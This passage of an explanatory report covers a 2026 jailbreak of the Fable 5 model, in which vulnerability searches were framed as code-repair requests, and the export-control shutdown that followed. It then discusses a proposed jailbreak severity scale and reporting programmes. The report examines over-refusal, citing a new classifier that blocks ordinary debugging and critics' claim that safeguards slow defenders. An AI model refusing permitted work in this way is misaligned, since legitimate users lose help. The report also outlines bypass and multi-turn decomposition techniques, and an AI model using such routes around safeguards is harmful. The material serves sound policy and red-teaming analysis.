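The tests before release gave some grounds for confidence. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though UK AISI "made progress towards" one in a brief first round of testing. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single, openly harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. The partner's test did not cover a series of requests that looked like routine programming.

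Anthropic expected some attacks of that kind. It required business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. User-level monitoring depends on this type of record. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had a real downside with customers.

### From Amazon's test to the order

Amazon's researchers found the bypass within two days of the release. According to Herrera and Nolan, who spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about another subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threatened the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day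 and also raised concerns about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios does not name them or describe what they had found, so it is unclear whether they had evidence of their own or were reacting to Amazon's.

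The administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today, which summarises reporting by Politico. About six senior officials then joined three calls with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was limited to one method and not a serious threat. Bessent told Amodei that this was the wrong decision.

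An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off all users. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use.

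Telling Anthropic privately and telling a government were both in line with coordinated disclosure, but the speed was unusual. A software vendor commonly has weeks or months to prepare a fix, whereas Anthropic had at most three days between releasing the model and losing the right to offer it abroad.

### How a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter therefore applied to a customer in Paris, a French engineer working in Chicago and many of Anthropic's staff.

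To comply with the order while keeping the models online, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. It had no reliable way to check this, and the order took effect immediately. People register for cloud services with an email address and are not asked their nationality, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Blocking foreign IP addresses would not have worked either, because users can disguise their location with a VPN and an American IP address does not show that the user is American. Anthropic decided that only a complete shutdown would ensure compliance.

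Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents. The rule was therefore a little narrower than news reports suggested, since they often described it as allowing access only to US citizens. The exclusion did not help Anthropic, which could not identify permanent residents any more easily than citizens.

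*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that a control like the ban on foreign staff could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from using the model. Politicians in France and Britain cited the shutdown as a reason to reduce their countries' dependence on American AI. One British member of parliament said that hospitals in the country had been using Fable 5.

### An uncertain legal basis

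Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something, without consulting the public first. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter was a poor fit for the rules it cited. One rule concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. Harvard Law Review's essay adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

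A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, but a Fable 5 user sends prompts and receives answers without seeing the model's parameters or code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The department might respond that access to the answers is equivalent to access to the technology, because a foreign company could copy a model's abilities through distillation. But under the same regulations, giving a foreign national the machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

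Rozenshtein was somewhat more sympathetic to the government and found the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. That argument would justify controlling those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep such answers from users. The legal question therefore depended partly on the factual dispute about Amazon's finding.

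On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what criteria would lead the department to restore access. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

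### What the researchers found

Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who read the report at Anthropic's request, gave the fullest public description of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but answered ordinary requests to fix code. The researchers still had to work manually to turn its output into test scripts.

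The model probably treated the two requests differently because a request to find weaknesses resembles what an attacker would ask, while a request to repair a program resembles what its owner would ask. Repairing a flaw requires finding it first, so the answer to the repair request contains much of what the answer to the other request would have. This is an especially clear case of the dual-use problem because the legitimate task includes the suspicious one.

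Public descriptions of the output differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Its 30 June post added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on such proofs of concept, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris described the code as scripts for testing repairs.

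All three may have been describing the same thing. To confirm that a repair works, a programmer runs a test that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. A program that triggers a flaw is also a common starting point for an attack, although it can be far from a usable weapon. The choice of label therefore depends more on who is expected to use the program than on its code.

Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, also described its contents to the Wall Street Journal. Morris said that Fable 5 had revealed bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". The two specialists reached similar conclusions, but *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s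 most powerful models* (2026) confirms that the report remained private, so nobody else could check their reading.

### The case for the order

Officials based their case on Anthropic's own statement that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only its safeguards kept the general public from using them. Amazon had bypassed one of those safeguards almost immediately. Officials reasoned that if a research team in the United States could do that, a foreign adversary could too.

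On this view, the fact that Amazon's examples were minor did not settle the matter. They showed what one team had tried in two days, and a hostile intelligence service could apply the same approach to harder targets for longer. An official told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). If the danger were real, a delay of that length would be worth accepting, since the government could restore access later but could not undo a successful attack.

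Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

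The government has published no technical analysis to support this case, so the description of a cyber weapon rests on officials' word. The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Vetted users of Mythos 5 already had access without the cybersecurity safeguards, and they were using it to repair the kind of systems officials wanted to protect. An order covering only Fable 5 would have dealt with the risk Amazon reported. Concerns about who had access to Mythos, described below, explain the wider order better.

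The administration had other reasons to be hostile to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic was contesting the label in court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some export limits on frontier models may be justified, told CyberScoop that the dispute raised serious questions about the motive for the order.

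### Amazon's position

Amazon has said little. Its spokesperson said that, for a leading cloud provider, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share the details. The statement does not confirm that the government asked for the test, describe the finding, or endorse the order.

There is a good case for what Amazon did. It hosts computer systems for many businesses and public agencies, which would suffer if attackers gained a powerful new tool. A tester who believes a flaw endangers other people's systems has reason to warn someone besides the developer, especially if the developer considers the flaw unimportant. Jassy was reportedly concerned about all frontier models, which suggests he was not singling out Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected the call to lead to an export control.

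Amazon had conflicting financial interests. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, so the shutdown threatened its investment. Fortune (2026) attributes more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic. But Amazon also develops competing models, including the Nova series that Cisco tested. These interests do not show why Amazon acted, and its motive does not affect whether the finding was accurate.

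### The case that the finding was minor

Anthropic's best evidence was a comparison with other models. On 30 June it reported that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If an attacker could get the same output from another model without a bypass, Amazon had elicited a disallowed answer but shown little or no uplift.

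Anthropic ran the comparison itself while defending its main product and preparing to go public. It named the models, however, so anyone with the report could repeat the test. A more important limit is that the comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic says these were already known and relatively simple, which makes them a poor way to tell a strong model from a weak one.

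To find out whether the technique gave access to Fable 5's full abilities, testers would need to try it on harder problems that Mythos 5 can solve and Opus 4.8 cannot. Anthropic stated that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the evidence it published shows only that Amazon's examples did not require them.

Anthropic also argued that the government had set an impossible standard. No developer can stop every narrow jailbreak, so a rule that finding one justifies a recall would, in the company's view, halt new releases by every frontier developer. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The argument about the standard is strong, but it does not address the officials' other complaint, that the company had declined to pause while it worked on a fix.

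Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a bypass. She argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. In her view, developers could not remove the model's ability to fulfil them without making it worse at repairing software, which would hurt defenders while attackers turned to foreign and open-weight models. She drew on her experience renegotiating international export controls on "intrusion software". As first written in 2013, those rules accidentally covered the sharing of vulnerability reports and could have caused long delays for defenders.

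Her view has weight because she read the report and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. She also serves on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. However, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and her company sells vulnerability management services. Kahn (2026) gives a slightly weaker version of her position than her own post does, reporting her view that the jailbreak was easy but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

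Other security professionals agreed with her about the order. An open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, gathered more than 100 signatures (SC Media), including those of academics and people from Adobe, NVIDIA and Zoom (Defense One, 2026). The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders needed the models.

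The letter is good evidence that many practitioners expected the shutdown to harm their work, but weaker evidence about Amazon's finding, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. Many of them also had a direct interest in getting the model back. Their claim that the models were not unique contradicts Anthropic, which advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. Most signatories could not have tested Mythos 5, since only Glasswing partners had access to it.

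### Whether it was a jailbreak

Amazon had found a jailbreak by the usual definition. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities, and Amazon's researchers obtained the results of one. Anthropic later called this a bypass and classified it as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that reaches only into the safety margin.

That classification is open to question. Anthropic's diagram lists finding vulnerabilities as an ambiguous use, one step closer to danger than the safety margin. The company acknowledges that minor jailbreaks sometimes reach ambiguous uses, so the boundary between its categories is imprecise. Moussouris's objection is better understood as a criticism of where Anthropic drew the line. If the model should repair code for everyone, a safeguard that blocks it from doing so is mistaken, and bypassing that safeguard does no harm.

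Most of the public argument was therefore about how severe the finding was, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. Officials judged it by the power of the model behind the safeguard, while Anthropic judged it by the output Amazon had obtained. Both matter, but they can lead to opposite conclusions when a weak demonstration comes from a strong model.

### Where the accounts conflict

Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company had. Anthropic's source said the 90-minute demand came without any earlier sign that the government saw the release as a national security threat. A source close to the company said it had told the government about the planned launch several times and the government had not objected. Officials said they had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. One told Politico that export controls were "a last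 resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*.

Both could be partly right, since hours of phone calls on Friday would still be short notice for a product launched on Tuesday. The two sides disagree more seriously about what officials disclosed during those hours. Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specific details, while Sacks described a clear request to fix an identified jailbreak. Anthropic's statement that night shows that the company had by then seen a demonstration of the technique and a report it believed was the basis of the order, but not when it received them.

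Reports also differ on how Amazon came to tell the government. Herrera and Nolan, citing sources familiar with Amazon, describe an unplanned remark on a call about something else. Axios's sources said Amazon called officials to share an urgent report. A Politico source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's statement fits the Politico account best, but it is too general to show which account is correct.

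Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of other parts of the department and named CAISI. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, which he said the law did not require. His testimony does not establish who evaluated the risks, or whether they did so before or after Amazon's report.

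The reports about China are the hardest to assess. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group it was, how it got access or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. Details of the claim also changed as it spread. Nolan's summary says the suspected group used Amazon's jailbreak, and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5, although Albergotti refers to the Mythos model launched in April.

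The Washington Post later offered a possible explanation, which Herrera and Nolan summarise. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. The company later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

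If this is the episode behind the earlier report, that report was about access Anthropic had knowingly given to a partner the government distrusted, not a break-in. The episode has nothing to do with Fable 5's safeguards. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo concluded that the administration had been ready to act and that Amazon's report gave it the opportunity. That would explain why the order came so quickly and why it also covered Mythos 5. But this explanation rests on unnamed sources, and Sacks publicly attributed the order to the jailbreak.

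### Restoring access

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. The tone then improved. In an interview published late that week, President Trump suggested that Anthropic might have been a national security threat a week earlier but no longer was, according to Quartz (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and reserved the right to change the list at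 any time. He did not specify in the letter how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became generally available again on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding more. Anthropic also promised to cooperate more closely with the government and began working with Amazon and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

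### The new classifier and its cost

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. The quoted assessment comes from Anthropic's post, which includes no measurements or test conditions to support it. The assessment also applies to the old safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed, and this is consistent with Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor.

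The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind it or a success rate for variations, which an attacker would try next. Like OpenAI's 2025 tests of its fixes, the result gives little information about new methods.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a user who repeated Amazon's work might get much the same result from the weaker model. The classifier does prevent the use of Fable 5's greater ability on requests of this kind, which is a sensible goal if the government was worried about harder targets.

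Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It said it would try to reduce these errors but did not publish the size of the increase. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She argued that large organisations might qualify for Mythos 5, but most organisations that need help never would and would have to use the weaker model. She also expected other US developers to tighten their safeguards to avoid similar orders.

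Her prediction about defenders follows because repairing a flaw overlaps with finding one, so a classifier that sees only the request cannot block one without blocking some of the other. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much more Fable 5 could have helped an attacker than Opus 4.8 does. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a measurement of that difference under Amazon's technique.

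## The proposed scale for jailbreak severity, July 2026

The dispute over Amazon's report was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that developers had no shared standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. In the first days of July it published an early draft of a severity scale it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

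Software security already has a scale of this kind, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need one too, because developers will never eliminate them, just as they will never eliminate software flaws. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers therefore have to decide which jailbreaks matter most.

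Before rating a jailbreak, testers have to establish that it worked, and researchers had no agreed method for that either. *JADES* (2025) describes how this uncertainty prevents rigorous comparison of attacks, and proposes splitting a prohibited question into parts and checking the answer to each. Anthropic's scale covers the next step, judging how much harm a successful jailbreak could lead to.

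### Five levels and four axes

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so a CJS-4 jailbreak is much more than twice as bad as a CJS-2.

A grader rates each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

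| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
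| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort turns the known technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak that gives expert-level hacking help but takes great skill with language models to use would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

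The reliability of the output also affects capability gain. Anthropic lowers the score when an attacker still needs expertise to separate correct output from incorrect output, such as when a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real.

### How the scores combine

The grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is a CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

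Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which helps explain why adding the scores makes sense. If each point stood for a threefold increase in risk, two points would stand for a ninefold increase, so adding points would amount to multiplying risks. Multiplying is reasonable because the expected harm depends on the damage from each attack times the number of attacks.

However, zero points on such a scale means multiplying by one, so it doesn't reduce the total. A well-known, easy jailbreak that provides no capability gain could therefore still get a fairly high score from the other axes. Anthropic prevents this with a separate rule that stops scoring and assigns CJS-0 if capability gain is zero.

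Another rule lets graders use their judgement to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. They might raise it because the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if the weakness will take a long time to fix or becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed jailbreak.

This rule stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing level and then explaining it away, but the developer can still give low scores on the individual axes. It is also unclear whether judgement can raise the level of a finding that scored zero for capability gain, since scoring stops at that point.

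### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw, first around when it became public in December 2021 and then today.

For December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw. The jailbreak would then give an attacker something valuable and unavailable elsewhere, so it gets a higher level. Today the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops at CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

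The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that many frontier developers belong to, had already warned in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a cyber capability that is advanced today "may become commonplace defensive practice in the future". A CJS level therefore needs a date, and developers may have to reassess old findings as other tools improve.

Because the baseline moves, CJS levels can fall without Anthropic fixing anything. If another company released an open-weight model as good at hacking as Fable 5, many Fable 5 jailbreaks would drop to CJS-0. The lower ratings would correctly reflect how much each jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. But the public would be in more danger than before, so a fall in CJS levels is not evidence that the world has become safer.

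Capability gain is also hard to measure when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose one technique gets the same dangerous help from two models, and no other tool provides that help. If each developer counted the other's model as an existing tool, both could report zero capability gain. A fair comparison would have to exclude any help that other models provide only when jailbroken.

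### Scoring a series of requests

Multi-step prompting often takes skill and patience, which lowers the score for ease of weaponization. Amazon's researchers, for example, had to turn Fable 5's output into test scripts by hand. But Anthropic scores this axis assuming the attacker already knows the technique, so ten questions that anyone could copy and paste might score high even if they took months to devise.

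Automation can also remove most of the human effort. In the 2025 experiments by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, a weak model divided up the questions for GPT-5 and combined the replies. A grader who considered only human effort would underrate such an attack.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a rival scale that also has four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. It handles conversations differently, using depth to record whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. "Unlocks" means how dangerous the resulting content is, and "diffusion" means how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

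More turns could therefore make a jailbreak look worse on CNAS's scale but milder on Anthropic's, because the two scales measure different things. A jailbreak that needs many turns takes more effort from the attacker, whereas one that keeps working over many turns lets the attacker complete more of a harmful project. Ideally, a grader would record both how many turns a jailbreak needs and how long it keeps working.

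Graders also have to decide whether to score each answer separately or everything the user has obtained by the end. If each answer adds little to what a search engine provides, a grader who scores them separately could give every one zero for capability gain and never assess the combination. That would be a mistake because, as Glukhov and colleagues' theory shows, answers that reveal little separately can reveal a secret together. Anthropic touches on this under breadth, noting that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a harmful process.

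Some harmful combinations of answers may fall outside the scale. Anthropic defines a jailbreak as a way to bypass safeguards, but a user who asks only permitted questions has not bypassed anything. The answers could still add up to serious help, and developers would need another way to rate it.

### The choice of comparison tools

The score for Amazon's finding could depend entirely on which tools are used for comparison. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models matched Amazon's results from Fable 5. If those models count as existing tools, the capability gain is zero or close to it, and if it is zero, the other three axes do not matter. If the comparison includes only conventional software such as scanners, the gain could be higher. The grader would then have to consider, for instance, that Amazon found the technique within two days of the release.

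Anthropic counts "other, weaker AI models" as existing tools, which is sensible because attackers can use those models too. But the score also depends on which tasks the tester tries, and one based only on Amazon's simple examples would not address officials' concern about harder targets.

The scale at least makes part of the dispute testable. Anthropic and the government could have agreed on a set of difficult problems and the comparison models before seeing any results, which would have made it harder for either side to choose a test that favoured its position.

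### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how it responds to jailbreaks of its own models. A developer is in some ways well placed to score these jailbreaks, since it can run the model without safeguards and look for signs that attackers are already using the technique. But it has a reason to choose low scores. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation.

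Gleave and Barton-Cooper both have experience of reporting jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and says that companies listen but dispute severity and set their own timetables for fixes. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced dangerous answers about chemical weapons. He received only an automated reply, and a severity scale is of little use if nobody reads the report.

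Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. In the longer term, they would like an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and coordinate publication.

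CNAS proposes that the government, through CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. This would help with jailbreaks that affect several developers, and the government could do the comparison tests itself. But officials might not be neutral, given the administration's separate legal dispute with Anthropic.

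Resilient Cyber would prefer that an established standards group maintain the scale, because companies that maintain a scale for their own products will face doubts about its credibility. It suggests the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the security organisation OWASP that was at version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency. Moving the scale there would give more people a say, though several of the same companies would still be involved.

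### What a severity level leaves out

Agreeing on a jailbreak's severity level would not settle how a government should respond. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. The draft does not link any level to an export control or a recall. CNAS lists possible responses, from fixing the individual jailbreak to requiring verified identities or cutting off public access. It recommends stronger and faster action for higher risks but does not set a threshold for each response.

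Experience with CVSS suggests that a single score is a poor basis for such decisions. According to Resilient Cyber, US federal agencies for years used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores did not show whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed to the internet. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced those rules with a decision process that considers such circumstances.

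The same gap exists for jailbreaks. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot may do little more than produce text, but the same jailbreak could let an attacker take over a company's servers if the model has access to them. The four axes describe the technique and its output, so an organisation would have to assess its own exposure separately.

### Why biology would need a different scale

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want shared severity scales for other catastrophic risks, but the CJS scale would need substantial changes to work for biology. It gives its highest capability scores to jailbreaks that help experts, while much of the concern in biology is about novices. A jailbreak that helped only novices might score low on the CJS scale even though developers' biological safeguards are meant to prevent it.

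The breadth score would also need rethinking. A hacking technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which makes sense when software companies can fix that vulnerability. But help with a single dangerous pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and there may be no quick fix.

Capability gain would also be much harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity. A cybersecurity tester can give the same code to several models and see which ones find the flaw. The corresponding test in biology may require specialists or a long laboratory trial, and the two large trials of novices gave very different results. A developer could seldom run such a test in the days after receiving a report.

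*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a scale from the security group 0DIN that already covers chemical and biological threats. The scale scores a model's output from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content it contains, and these scores contribute to an overall rating from 0 to 10. Graders don't need to choose comparison tools, which makes the rating quicker and easier to repeat. But a long passage available in any textbook could score higher than a short answer containing something new.

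### The cost to defenders

Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who read Amazon's report, objected that stricter safeguards slow down the people who fix software. Willison (2026) includes a report that Anthropic was not paying her for her assessment. In Luta Security's July post, she compared the new restrictions to 1990s US export controls on strong encryption, which led companies to ship weak encryption that attackers could break. She wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and add heavily to computing costs.

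Anthropic accepts much of this. It classifies debugging and the repair of simple or already identified flaws as benign, and considers blocks on such work probable errors. It classifies finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as "low-risk dual use", and expects to allow many of these requests but still block a large share. The company argues that this safety margin catches more dangerous requests, which lets it offer the model's other abilities to everyone. It will also block penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with permission, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

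Moussouris and Anthropic therefore disagree mainly about how many mistaken refusals are worth accepting. Her argument that attackers can use another model is strong for tasks that other models do equally well, but weaker for finding vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can detect, which is the use Anthropic most wants to block.

The CJS scale supports her position in one important respect. A jailbreak that provides only what other models already offer is a CJS-0, yet Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to a finding it considered roughly of this kind. If governments accepted the scale and trusted the comparison with other models, a developer could leave such a jailbreak unfixed and spare defenders the extra refusals.

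### A public channel for reports

Along with the scale, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies. Anyone can submit a possible cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the programme does not pay for reports, but researchers do not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected companies.

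This was a considerable change, because Anthropic had previously excluded jailbreaks from its ordinary bug bounty and asked people to report them by email. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate programme for universal jailbreaks, which gives accepted applicants free access to a model for testing. That programme still covers biological and chemical weapons, and participants may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent.

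Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the Fable 5 shutdown, rather than to the severity of the risks. There is also a safety reason for more secrecy in biology, because dangerous instructions remain dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak. That reason justifies withholding prompts and answers, but not permanently banning researchers from saying that a jailbreak existed and how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow researchers to publish both facts.

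Unpaid reporting may attract fewer skilled testers than a bounty would. But the freedom to warn other developers matters a great deal for jailbreaks that work on several models, and the older programme's terms did not make clear whether participants had that freedom.

### Anthropic's promises to the government

On 30 June Anthropic also promised the US government that designated agencies would get earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so officials could test both before a broad release. Anthropic staff would work alongside the testers, and the company would provide computing power for government testing and research.

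Anthropic promised to quickly investigate any significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse it identified and notify the appropriate officials, then let them test the new safeguards. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The promises do not define "significant" or set a deadline for notification. An agreed CJS level could serve as the definition, for example if notice were required for anything at CJS-3 or above, but Anthropic did not propose such a rule.

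These promises are voluntary, like most of the earlier arrangements. Anthropic said it would work towards a shared voluntary industry standard, and also called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

### The executive order and its clearinghouse

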